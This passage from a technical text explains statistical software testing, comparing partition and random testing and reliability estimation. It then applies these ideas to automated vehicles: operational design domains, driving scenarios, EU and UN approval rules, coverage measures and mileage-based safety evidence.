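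Chen and Yu measured the size of a class by counting its inputs. The proof also works if $p_i$ is the stratum weight from the operational profile, as long as the tests within each class follow that profile.

In 2000, Chen and Yu proved that no other allocation gives this guarantee. Under any other allocation, some class $i$ receives $n_i$ tests, fewer than $np_i$. Suppose failures are rare and all lie in that class. Partition testing then finds one with probability of about $n_i\theta_i$. Random testing finds one with probability of about $n\theta = np_i\theta_i$, which is larger. The even split does worse than random testing for the same reason when all the failures are in A.

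Exact proportions often give a class a fractional number of tests. *On the Effectiveness of Test Case Allocation Schemes in Partition Testing* (Chan, Chen and Tse, 1997) gives the example of two classes with 64% and 36% of the inputs. Ten tests should split into 6.4 and 3.6, so the tester has to choose either 6 and 4 or 7 and 3. If the overall failure rate is again 1%, the detection probabilities are as follows.

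| Split | All failures in the larger class | All failures in the smaller class |
|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 9.0% | 10.7% |
| 7 and 3 | 10.4% | 8.1% |
| Random | 9.6% | 9.6% |

Neither split is completely safe, but 6 and 4 has the better worst case. In Chen and Yu's procedure for choosing such splits, the tester gives every class one test, then gives each further test to the class with the fewest tests relative to its size. Here the procedure produces the 6 and 4 split.

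In 1998, Ntafos objected that exactly proportional allocation can require an enormous number of tests and that it forces partition testing to imitate a weaker method. The first objection is serious when some classes are tiny. If a class holds one input in 10,000, its proportional share of 100 tests is a hundredth of a test, so giving it even one test gives it 100 times its share.

Chen and colleagues replied that they had never called the method optimal or told anyone to run more tests just to get exact proportions. They recommend it, or the closest practical approximation, to testers who know nothing about where the failures are and want to avoid a bad result. They also deny that partition testing is always stronger than random testing, because a poor allocation can make it weaker.

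Chan and colleagues explain that partition testing keeps its advantage over random testing if the tester samples more heavily from the classes with higher failure rates. The tester only needs to know how the classes rank by failure rate, which past failures or the complexity of each function might suggest.

Safe partitioning has a fairly small benefit over random testing. Chen and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment on published programs into which researchers had inserted errors. The testers divided the input space into as many equal classes as they had tests and ran one test in each. This improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average, with results ranging from no significant improvement to 27%.

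### Unknown failure rates and unequal costs

The guarantee for proportional allocation holds wherever the failures are. Gutjahr (1999), in *Partition testing vs. random testing*, instead treats the failure rate of each class as a random variable, since nobody knows it before testing. Gutjahr argues that earlier analyses favored random testing because they treated failure rates as known. If the class failure rates are independent and have the same expected value, partition testing does no worse than random testing. The two methods tie when the rates are known and equal, and otherwise partition testing can be up to $k$ times as likely to find a failure, where $k$ is the number of classes.

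An example with 25 classes, one of which contains nearly all the inputs, shows where the factor of $k$ comes from. Each class independently has a 1% chance of failing on every input and otherwise never fails. Almost all of 25 random tests land in the big class, where they all give the same result, so the chance that they find a failure is only about 1%. One test per class finds a failure if any of the 25 classes fails, which has probability $1-0.99^{25}$, or about 22%.

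One test per class is far from proportional here, so it could do worse than random testing on a particular program, but it does better on average over the programs the tester considers possible. This advantage depends on the classes having equal expected failure rates. A tester who suspects that the big class has a much higher failure rate than the others should put more tests there.

All these comparisons give both methods the same number of tests, but a partition test may cost more because someone or something has to work out the classes. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, calculate how much more it can cost before the advantage disappears. They generously assume perfectly uniform classes and a systematic tester who samples each class exactly once. Their measure of progress is the share $x$ of all inputs that lie in classes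 with at least one test. Beyond a cost of

$$\frac{1}{e\,x(1-x)}$$

times that of a random test, they expect random testing to reach $x$ sooner. For $x = 90\%$ the limit is about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test has to take less than 41. In their experiments, systematic testing had to be considerably faster than that to stay ahead.

### Finding failures and estimating reliability

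Most of these studies count testing as successful if it finds at least one failure. Boland, Singh and Cukic (2002), in *Stochastic orders in partition and random testing of software*, instead considered the number of faults found, and established conditions under which partition testing tends to find more. However, this number is still a poor guide to how often users will run into the faults that remain.

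*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares *debug testing*, which looks for failures, with *operational testing*, which draws tests from the operational profile. Because programmers can fix the failures that either kind reveals, the paper judges each by the failure rate that remains afterwards.

They group failing inputs into regions and assume that one failed test in a region leads programmers to fix the whole region. Let $r_j$ be the probability that an input in ordinary use falls in region $j$, and let $d_j$ be the probability that a debug test does. If the debug tester draws $T$ tests from one distribution over all inputs, the expected failure rate afterwards is

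$$\sum_j r_j(1-d_j)^T$$

In operational testing $d_j$ equals $r_j$, so the tests tend to find the failures that users meet most often first.

One of their examples is a program with a large failure region that users hit 1% of the time and five small ones that they hit 0.1% of the time each, for an overall failure rate of 1.5%. The tester can run six tests. A debug tester with good intuition has put each region in a separate class and runs one test per class. Each test aimed at a small region has a 50% chance of hitting it, but the test aimed at the large region has only a 1% chance.

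| | Operational testing | Debug testing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a failure | 8.7% | 96.9% |
| Expected failure rate after fixes | 1.44% | 1.24% |
| Chance of a final failure rate of 1% or less | 5.8% | 4.1% |

The debug tester is eleven times as likely to find a failure but lowers the expected failure rate only a little further. The debug tester is also less likely to get the rate down to 1%, because that requires fixing either the large region or all five small ones. Frankl and colleagues call the extreme case "the debugger's nightmare", in which testers keep finding failures but the program hardly improves. They concede that the example is somewhat contrived. If the debug tester were certain to hit every small region, the failure rate would always get down to 1%.

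The better method can also change as testing goes on. In another of their examples, debug tests are good at finding the one large region but almost never find any of the 19 small ones. After 400 tests, the expected failure rate is 0.226% with debug testing and 0.250% with operational testing. After 10,000 tests, it is still 0.19% with debug testing but only 0.07% with operational testing.

The simulations with rarely used classes and Gutjahr's analysis are the most relevant results for a tester who wants to find failures. Both support giving small classes a larger share of tests than their share of use, at least when the tester has some reason to suspect failures there.

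For a tester who wants to estimate reliability, the proportional allocation theorem is more useful than its origins in bug-finding suggest. It implies that a program with a given failure rate is no more likely to survive proportional tests than random ones. The bound from a clean run of random tests therefore carries over. If 299 tests, split in proportion to the stratum weights and drawn from the operational profile within each class, all pass, the overall failure rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. (Rounding the split to whole tests weakens this slightly.)

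The same bound doesn't hold for an even split. Suppose the tester runs 150 tests in class A, which holds 90% of the inputs, and 149 in class B. A program that fails on 1% of all inputs, all of them in A, would pass every test about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

Even a clever partition doesn't reduce the number of tests needed to bound the failure rate at a given confidence level. Hamlet and Taylor consider 100 classes with one successful test in each. If the classes have equal weights, these results give 99% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 4.5%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million would take about 4.6 million successful tests drawn from the operational profile.

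Only debug testing has a realistic chance of removing extremely rare failures. But as Frankl and colleagues point out, even if it succeeds, it can't show how reliable the program has become, and demonstrating that reliability by operational testing would take an infeasible number of tests.

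## Operational design domains and driving scenarios

An automated vehicle's input space includes every road, every kind of weather and everything other people might do in front of it. Makers therefore restrict this space before they divide it, by declaring the conditions in which the vehicle will drive itself. They then test situations that could arise in those conditions.

### What an operating domain contains

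The declared conditions are the vehicle's *operational design domain*, or ODD. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary of driving automation, defines it as the operating conditions for which engineers specifically designed the system. These conditions can include limits on weather, place and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, defines it in almost the same way.

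The international standard ISO 34503 provides a taxonomy for describing an ODD. Its three main headings are scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, as in the British specification BSI PAS 1883. The maker of a driverless shuttle might declare the following ODD.

| Heading | Attribute | Declared condition |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Place | One business park in Gothenburg |
| Scenery | Roads | Clear markings, lanes 2.7 to 3.2 m wide |
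| Environmental conditions | Weather | Dry or light rain, no fog or snow |
| Environmental conditions | Light | Daylight |
| Dynamic elements | Traffic | Cars, cyclists and pedestrians, no trams |
| Dynamic elements | The shuttle itself | Up to 25 km/h |

A full ODD is much longer. *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) uses a machine-readable version of the ISO taxonomy with about 300 entries.

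*Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes restrictive ODDs, which include only the conditions the maker lists, from permissive ones, which include everything the maker doesn't rule out. If the shuttle's maker forgets about hail, a restrictive ODD excludes it, but under a permissive ODD the maker has in effect promised that the shuttle can handle it.

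The shuttle can encounter conditions outside the ODD its maker declared, such as fog that arrives halfway through a trip. An ODD also doesn't include how often each condition occurs, so it isn't an operational profile. Identical shuttles with the same ODD would encounter light rain much more often in Bergen than in Seville.

### From conditions to scenarios

A tester can't run a test from a list of conditions alone. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) point out that an operational design domain specifies where a vehicle may drive but not what it must be able to do there. They combine the conditions with 21 behaviors, such as changing lanes or docking at a loading bay, to produce families of tests. One test might be a lane change in the rain at 105 km/h into a two-second gap.

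Engineers often describe the surroundings in such a test with a six-layer model from PEGASUS, a German research project on highway automation. *6-Layer Model for a Structured Description and Categorization of Urban Traffic* (2020) extends the model to cities. For a car that cuts in on a motorway, the layers might look like this.

| Layer | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Road network, signs and markings | Straight motorway, two lanes each way |
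| 2. Roadside structures | Crash barrier |
| 3. Temporary changes to these | No roadworks |
| 4. Moving objects | The automated vehicle and a slower car |
| 5. Environment | Dry, daylight |
| 6. Digital information | No messages from other vehicles |

The layers describe a scene at one moment, and a *scenario* describes how scenes develop over time. Menzel and colleagues (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, distinguish three levels of detail. A *functional* scenario describes the situation in words. A *logical* scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each a range. A *concrete* scenario fixes one value for every parameter, and only concrete scenarios can become tests that a vehicle can run. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, found that these levels were the most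 common way of classifying scenarios in the earlier work they reviewed.

### One cut-in, from sentence to test

The functional scenario is that a slower car moves into the automated vehicle's lane a short distance ahead. A logical version could have three parameters:

- the automated vehicle's speed, from 80 to 120 km/h
- the other car's speed, from 60 to 100 km/h
- the gap between them when the other car enters the lane, from 10 to 60 m

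One concrete scenario has speeds of 110 and 70 km/h and a gap of 15 m. To turn it into a test, the tester has to choose where to run it (say, in a simulator) and state what the vehicle should do.

The 2022 text of the EU regulation has a rule for this. Let $v$ be the difference in speed and $\beta$ the vehicle's maximum deceleration. Braking uses up $v^2/(2\beta)$ of the gap. Before that, the vehicle needs a time $\rho$ to start braking and a time $\tau$ to reach full deceleration, and it closes the gap by about another $v(\rho+\tau/2)$. Dividing the total by $v$ gives the shortest time to collision at which the vehicle can still avoid hitting the other car:

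$$\text{TTC}_{\min} = \frac{v}{2\beta} + \rho + \frac{\tau}{2}$$

For most vehicles, the regulation sets $\beta = 6$ m/s², $\rho = 0.1$ s and $\tau = 0.3$ s. If passengers are standing or have no seat belts, $\beta$ is 2.4 m/s² and $\tau$ is 0.12 s. Multiplying a time by the speed difference gives the corresponding gap.

| Speed difference | Most vehicles | Standing or unbelted passengers |
|---|---|---|
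| 20 km/h | 0.71 s (4.0 m) | 1.32 s (7.3 m) |
| 40 km/h | 1.18 s (13.1 m) | 2.47 s (27.5 m) |
| 60 km/h | 1.64 s (27.3 m) | 3.63 s (60.5 m) |

In the example, the vehicle is travelling 40 km/h faster than the car cutting in and is 15 m behind it, a gap it would close in 1.35 seconds. To pass, it must avoid a collision if the other car was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. The regulation would not require this if the gap were 12 m, or if the vehicle were a bus with standing passengers and the gap were still 15 m.

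The tester still has to choose which values to test. Steps of 10 km/h and 5 m give 209 concrete scenarios in which the automated vehicle is the faster one. The rule requires most vehicles to avoid a collision in 198 of them. Halving the steps gives 1,386 scenarios, and no step is small enough to include every value.

A logical scenario is a stratum, and testing it on a grid relies on the vehicle behaving much the same between grid points as it does at them. With a speed difference of 40 km/h, the coarse grid includes gaps of 10 and 15 m, so a vehicle that crashes at 14 m would pass every test even though the regulation requires it to stop in time. Testers using boundary value analysis would add a test just above the 13.1 m boundary, which will catch a vehicle that brakes slightly too late.

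The EU regulation requires makers to support the ranges with evidence such as recorded driving and accident data. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) proposes assigning a concrete scenario from a recorded drive to a logical scenario if all its values fall within that scenario's ranges. A drive that fits no existing logical scenario leads to a new one. For critical scenarios, under the regulation, makers should also consider foreseeable values that no database contains yet.

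*On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) distinguishes concrete scenarios that fix attributes from those that fix whole trajectories. When only attributes are fixed, two runs that start with the same three values can end differently if the other car's simulated driver reacts to the automated vehicle.

### Known and unknown scenarios

A vehicle can be dangerous even when every part works as designed, for instance when low sun dazzles a camera. ISO 21448, a standard for such hazards, sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the vehicle handles them safely.

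| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Confirm by testing | Fix the vehicle or restrict its domain |
| Unknown | No hazard, but no evidence either | Search for them |

Developers aim to shrink both the known and unknown groups of unsafe scenarios until the remaining risk is acceptable. They can work through the known ones one at a time. Nobody can list the unknown ones, so developers look for them by analyzing what might go wrong and by driving in real traffic. Each one they find moves to the known group.

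Unknown unsafe scenarios can be ordinary. The crash at 14 m would be one, although it lies inside a logical scenario that the testers know well. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid cite the automated test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's software kept changing its classification of her and lost track of her path each time.

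### Scenarios in the UN rules

The United Nations forum that sets international vehicle standards bases its method for assessing automated driving on scenarios. The method combines simulation, track tests and drives in real traffic with an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after the vehicle goes on sale. A shared catalogue of scenarios lets assessors compare evidence from these sources.

Using several kinds of test helps because each misses some problems. In *Methodology for Test Case Allocation*, Skoglund and colleagues study a camera that watches the area behind a reversing truck. Their simulator can set the sun's position but can't reliably reproduce the glare of a low sun at certain angles, so they assign those tests to a scale-model truck with real hardware.

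The forum adopted its first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, as The Straits Times reported in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for members of a 1958 treaty, including the EU, Japan and South Korea. It binds the members that apply it, and they recognize each other's approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, is for members of a 1998 treaty, including the United States and China. It is a template that each country can decide whether to put into national law.

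As of early December 2026, Regulation No. 185 isn't in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it can't take effect before late January 2027. China has published its own mandatory standard, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

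According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026), a law firm's summary of the drafts, makers must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver within its ODD. The rules require the maker to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence for each claim, rather than prescribing fixed test procedures. Regulators check whether the maker's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

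Assessors can also run their own tests. Draft guidance on interpreting the rules, as summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, allows them to change the starting conditions or parameter ranges of scenarios the maker has already tested, and to test the vehicle inside its ODD, at the edge or outside it. This makes it harder for a maker to tune a vehicle to a known list of tests, but much depends on what an assessor considers foreseeable.

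### Why declaring a domain helps

Because the ODD limits the shuttle to one business park, in daylight, without fog or snow, its maker needs evidence of safety only under those conditions rather than everywhere. The ODD also lets an assessor check whether the test suite contains the right scenarios. It should include a scenario with light rain and a cyclist, but not one with a tram.

This helps only if the shuttle stays within its domain. The EU regulation therefore requires a vehicle to detect whether its ODD conditions hold. These conditions include rain, snow, fog, light, time of day, lane markings and type of road. The vehicle must also anticipate leaving the ODD and, if it reaches the boundary, carry out a *minimal risk manoeuvre*, which means slowing to a stop in the safest place it can find, normally braking no harder than 4 m/s². In equivalence partitioning, the conditions outside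 the ODD form an invalid class for which the required result is a safe stop.

The maker then has to test whether the shuttle detects that it has left its operational design domain, as well as how it drives. If fog arrives on one trip in 1,000 and the shuttle fails to notice it one time in 50, the shuttle will continue in untested conditions on one trip in 50,000. To show with 95% confidence that the shuttle misses fog less than 2% of the time, the maker needs 149 independent trips without a miss, in fog representative of what the shuttle will meet. Even a correct response carries some risk, because a shuttle that stops in fog can be hit from behind.

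### A domain in whose terms?

Ryan and McDermid object that people write ODDs in human terms, while a neural network receives arrays of numbers. "Light rain" and "cyclist" are human categories, and nothing guarantees that the network's performance varies with them. Ryan and McDermid give the example of an image-recognition network that classified street art on a building as a bus. Fog and rain are hard for people to see through, but they may not be the conditions in which a network performs worst. In their view, adding detail to the ODD or testing more unusual cases will at best address a few more weaknesses, and may create false confidence.

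This is a serious problem for a tester who runs only a few tests in each category. If the vehicle brakes for street art, its failures in the stratum "daylight, dry, no trams" are concentrated in a part that no entry in the ODD describes. The uniformity assumption then fails, much as it did for Wiesbrock's classifier that had trouble with black dogs.

The objection is weaker when a tester estimates the failure rate from random trips in normal service. If 1% of trips pass the street art, about 1% of the test trips will too, even if no one has thought of it as a category.

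Detecting exits from the ODD is a harder problem to fix. A shuttle can carry a rain sensor, but no ordinary sensor can detect that the network will misread the current image. Restrictive ODDs don't solve this either. They exclude values the maker didn't list for an attribute, such as hail under "weather", but they can't exclude values of an attribute the maker left out altogether. Skoglund and colleagues had to add the position of the sun to their template before it could represent the glare problem.

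Ryan and McDermid suggest examining the trained network to find where it actually works, then using the result to look for gaps in the human-written ODD and build better exit detectors. They admit they don't know how feasible this is. Someone would have to translate the network's internal representation into terms a safety engineer can use, and retraining could change the result. Until such methods exist, a human-written ODD is still useful for setting the limits of the tests, but it is weak evidence that the conditions inside it are alike for the network.

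### Micro-domains

Even if the categories are right, testers still have to derive test cases from them. Schäfer and Cichon (2025), in *Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes*, argue that this step has no established structure and that the completeness of an ODD taxonomy remains theoretical. They propose starting with a *micro-ODD*, a domain so narrow that a tester can write down the cases directly, and covering a larger domain with a mosaic of micro-ODDs.

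One study simulated a shunting locomotive at a rail yard in Munich. The locomotive had to move from one particular track to another in clear weather, between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. The study split the route into four scenarios, starting a new one wherever the track layout added something new.

They also replaced the usual list of obstacles, such as people, animals and lost cargo, with a plain cube. Its edge length ranged from 0.5 m, the size of the smallest object the locomotive must recognize, to 3 m, roughly the size of a freight wagon. They ran each of eight scenario variations once with each of six cube sizes and once without a cube, for a total of 56 runs.

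The runs exposed several faults. The locomotive generally detected cubes smaller than 2 m but missed larger ones because of default settings in the software that groups laser measurements into objects. It braked for cubes on a neighboring track because its digital map represented 1.5 km of curving track with only 27 points. With no obstacle ahead, it drove past its destination because nobody had programmed it to stop there.

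The missed cubes illustrate Ryan and McDermid's concern. A person would expect small obstacles to be the hardest to detect, and a tester who tried only the smallest cube would have concluded that detection worked. Schäfer and Cichon found the problem because they varied the cube's size in steps across the whole range.

A cube is a reasonable stand-in here because the locomotive's software only checks whether something is in the way, without identifying it. Schäfer and Cichon suggest that arguing from generic shapes could spare makers from listing every possible obstacle. This argument would be much less convincing for a system that treats a pedestrian differently from a cardboard box, since its response to a cube reveals little about its response to a person.

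With one run per combination, the experiment can reveal faults but provides very little information about failure rates. The number of micro-domains could also grow quickly. Three kinds of weather, three levels of light and ten routes would make 90 micro-domains, and 56 runs in each would come to 5,040. A simulator could handle that many, but the tests with low sun might need real hardware.

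## Measuring how much of an operating domain has been tested

Engineers have several ways to measure how much of an ODD their tests cover, and the same tests can score 100% on one measure and almost nothing on another. Some measure *completeness*, the share of possible conditions that the tests include, and others measure *representativeness*, how closely the mix of tests matches the mix of conditions the system meets in use. European aviation guidance calls for both, as Stefani, Christensen and colleagues explain in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026).

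### Counting classes and combinations

The simplest measure is the share of listed classes that have at least one test. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of 95 kinds of road conflict, such as a car turning across another's path, taken from a large study of ordinary drivers. People watch clips of about ten seconds and mark the conflicts in each. Because this is expensive, the researchers train one AI model to imitate the human labels and a smaller one to imitate the first. If a model mislabels a clip, a conflict that never occurred can count as covered.

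The score also depends on how finely the list divides driving. The 95 conflicts belong to 13 broader categories. Thirteen clips, one from each category, would cover 100% of the categories but only about 14% of the conflicts.

Even a full score doesn't measure what the list leaves out. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) therefore separates two questions: whether the driving data contain everything relevant in the ODD, and whether the scenarios describe everything relevant in the data. Mühlenstädt and Bause offer a way to check the second question in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026). They turn each recorded traffic scene into a graph that shows which vehicles follow, drive beside or face each other. They then search the graph for standard patterns, such as two cars in one lane and a third in the next,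 and calculate the share of road users that fit a pattern. A low share means the list of patterns is incomplete.

Conditions also occur together. Suppose an ODD has ten attributes with four values each, such as four kinds of weather and four levels of traffic. It has $4^{10}$, or 1,048,576, full combinations. It has 720 pairs of values (45 ways to choose two attributes times 16 ways to set them) and 7,680 triples (120 ways to choose three attributes times 64 ways to set them).

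Four tests are enough to use every value once. Their coverage is as follows.

| What the tester counts | Total | Covered by four tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| Pairs | 720 | 180 | 25% |
| Triples | 7,680 | 480 | 6.25% |
| Full combinations | 1,048,576 | 4 | 0.0004% |

Covering all pairs still takes few tests. A random test has a 1 in 16 chance of including any given pair, so some test always covers at least a sixteenth of the remaining pairs. Picking such a test each time leaves at most $720 \times (15/16)^n$ pairs after $n$ tests. This falls below one at $n = 102$, so 102 tests are enough. The same argument gives 569 tests for all triples, and good software needs fewer in both cases.

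According to Mühlenstädt and Bause, coverage arguments in automated driving usually consider one factor at a time, or at most combinations of two or three. This is reasonable if failures require only two or three conditions together. But any four attributes have 256 possible combinations of values, and 102 tests can cover at most 102 of them. A suite with 100% pair coverage could therefore easily miss a failure that occurs only with one particular combination of four values.

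### Continuous conditions

Speeds and distances are continuous, so testers usually divide each range into bins and count the bins that contain a test. The cut-in scenario has three parameters. With ten bins for each, there are 1,000 combinations of bins, and 500 tests in different combinations cover half of them. With twenty bins for each, there are 8,000 combinations, and the same tests cover about 6%.

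*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reviews several other measures that avoid bins. One uses the convex hull of the tests, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all, but ignores how densely the tests fill it. In the cut-in scenario, eight tests at the extreme corners would score 100% even with no tests between them. Another draws a ball around each test and adds up the volumes, so the result depends on the radius and can exceed 100%. A third, kernel density estimation, spreads each test smoothly over its surroundings, which scales better and shows where tests are sparse.

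### Weighting by exposure

These measures all count a rare condition as much as a common one. Exposure-weighted coverage instead adds up the stratum weights of the tested classes. Suppose a shuttle's ODD has 1,000 classes, and the 50 most common account for 95% of its driving. Testing only those 50 gives 5% coverage by class and 95% by exposure, while testing only the other 950 gives 95% by class and 5% by exposure.

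Exposure-weighted coverage doesn't depend on how many tests each class gets. To compare the proportions, Stefani and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where $P(x)$ is the share of condition $x$ in the target distribution and $Q(x)$ is its share in the tests. The divergence is zero when the two match. If it rains on 30% of trips but in only 10% of tests, $D$ is about 0.15, on the border between "good" and "moderate" on the team's scale. They chose this scale themselves, since the guidance sets no thresholds.

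They rejected the more familiar chi-squared test as unsuitable for large data sets. If it rains in 31% of tests instead of 30%, the chi-squared test would typically reject the match at the 5% level after about 8,000 tests, although the difference hardly matters. The divergence is only 0.0002 however many tests there are.

The divergence has the opposite weakness. Suppose fog occurs on one trip in 1,000 and the suite contains no fog at all. The formula would give infinity, so the team replaces shares of zero with one in a million. The result is about 0.006, which counts as "excellent". The team therefore needs to check completeness separately.

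Exposure weights can also turn test results into an overall failure rate if the tests within each class are representative, but often they aren't. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) points out that testers normally generate concrete scenarios from a distribution they expect to be more efficient, for example with an optimization algorithm. If the algorithm favors scenarios likely to cause crashes, the crash rate in those tests will greatly overstate the risk in ordinary driving.

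### Scenario types nobody has seen

Exposure weights exist only for types that someone has listed. For the rest, testers can use the Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953. It works for scenario types as well as kinds of failure. If $f_1$ types have each appeared exactly once in $n$ observations, the chance that the next observation is of a new type is about $f_1/n$.

We can see why by shuffling the record and looking at the last observation. Its type is new if no other observation shares it, which is true of exactly the $f_1$ observations whose types occur once. The chance that one of them comes last is $f_1/n$. Strictly, this estimates the probability of a new type after $n-1$ observations, but one more makes little difference in a long record.

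Suppose a fleet has recorded 20,000 situations of 60 types, and eight of those types occurred only once. The estimated chance that the next situation is of a new type is 0.04%, or one in 2,500. If each shuttle meets 50 situations a day, a fleet of 50 shuttles would meet a new type about once a day.

The estimate assumes that the observations are independent draws from normal service. Twenty near-identical situations from one traffic jam break this assumption and can make a very rare type look common. The estimate also depends on how finely people define the types.

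A tester can also ask how much data is needed to observe every type above some frequency. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) treats this as a coupon collector's problem, like buying packets until one owns every card in a set. A simple calculation gives a rough bound. At most 1,000 types can each have a probability of 0.1% or more, and each has at most a $0.999^n$ chance of being absent from $n$ observations. The chance that any of them is absent is therefore at most $1{,}000 \times 0.999^n$, which falls below 5% at 9,899 observations. Observing one particular type of that frequency with 95% probability takes 2,995 observations.

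### Driving until the statistics suffice

A maker could avoid using scenario types by driving until the accident record is long enough. Human drivers in the US had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, calculated that automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse, as *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports. The rule of thumb for clean runs, $3/q$, gives the same answer when $q$ is the human death rate per mile.

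A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. According to Fortune (2016), the most any developer had logged at the time was about 1.3 million miles. Showing that automated vehicles are somewhat better than people takes even longer, because it requires distinguishing two similar rates. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's figure of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement.

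Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since reached the first of these distances. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and at its stated pace of over 4 million miles a week, it would have passed 275 million in July.

This doesn't complete Kalra and Paddock's test, which allows no deaths. The same calculation requires about 435 million miles with one death and about 578 million with two. The calculation also assumes that all the miles test one unchanging system, while Waymo keeps updating its software and expanding to new places. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety engineers, one contributor agrees with the researcher Phil Koopman that such assumptions are normally wrong. The contributor still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is certainly too optimistic.

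Less serious crashes are common enough to give clearer results. Waymo reported that, through March 2026, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 47 fewer crashes, which implies about three instead of 50. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) covers an independent study of about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

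Dividing the evidence by place or condition quickly leaves little in each category. Waymo's safety figures for Atlanta, which CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes, cover about 5.4 million miles. A typical driver would average about 1.2 serious or fatal crashes over that distance, but would still have about a 30% chance of having none. The miles driven through one kind of junction in the rain would provide even less evidence.

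### A probability model of the domain

Wiesbrock proposes combining a list of conditions with their frequencies in a *probabilistically extended ontology*. An *ontology* is a structured description of the things that can occur in a domain, their attributes, and the relations between them. Wiesbrock's extension adds the probability of every combination of classes. The main example is an automatic train that has to detect obstacles.

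The modeler first lists the attributes and divides each into classes. Wind, for example, can be calm, weak, moderate or strong. The modeler then gives each class a *marginal* probability, which is how often it occurs regardless of everything else, such as 25% for winter. For wind, the modeler can enter the general distribution of wind speeds in Germany, and software calculates how often the speed exceeds the threshold for "strong".

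The modeler then describes how the attributes depend on each other. Suppose it is cold 30% of the time and snows 5% of the time. If the two were independent, it would be warm and snowing 3.5% of the time. The modeler rules out that combination, and the software finds probabilities that satisfy this rule and keep the original totals of 30% and 5%.

| | Cold | Warm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 5% | 0% | 5% |
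| No snow | 25% | 70% | 95% |
| Total | 30% | 70% | 100% |

Looser dependencies work similarly. Temperature tends to peak around midday, so the modeler draws a curve $F(t)$ for the typical temperature at time $t$. The software chooses the joint distribution that minimizes the average distance $|T-F(t)|$ between the temperature and the curve while keeping the right totals for temperature and time. A noise setting loosens the link so a cold midday remains possible.

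For ten attributes with four values each, a complete table of probabilities has 1,048,575 independent entries, while specifying the marginals takes only 30 numbers, plus a description of each dependency.

To create a test, the software draws a combination of classes according to the model and then picks concrete values, such as a particular wind speed. The tester decides in advance how many tests to run. Let $p_0$ be the highest acceptable failure rate and $p$ the lower rate that the maker expects. If $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of rejecting a system that fails at rate $p$, and $\beta$ the accepted chance of approving one that fails at rate $p_0$, Wiesbrock's rule is

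$$\sqrt{n} \ge \frac{z_\alpha\,\sigma + z_\beta\,\sigma_0}{p_0-p}$$

Here $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result at failure rate $p$, and $\sigma_0$ is the same for $p_0$. The two $z$ values are quantiles of the normal distribution, 1.645 for a 5% risk. With $p_0 = 1\%$, $p = 0.5\%$ and both risks at 5%, the tester needs 3,129 tests and accepts the system if at most 22 fail. About a tenth as many tests, 299, would also support a 1% limit if none failed, but a system with a failure rate of 0.5% would achieve that only 22% of the time.

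### Where the probabilities come from

This approach depends on someone supplying the probabilities. Wiesbrock takes many of them from public statistics and weather tables. In *Coverage-Driven Verification*, Stefani and colleagues suggest using real-world data first, then reference simulations, then an assumption with a physical basis, then expert opinion or an existing standard. If none is available, the developer flags the parameter as undefined. Real-world data can be sparse, which *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) raises as a problem for methods that measure the distance between tests and reality.

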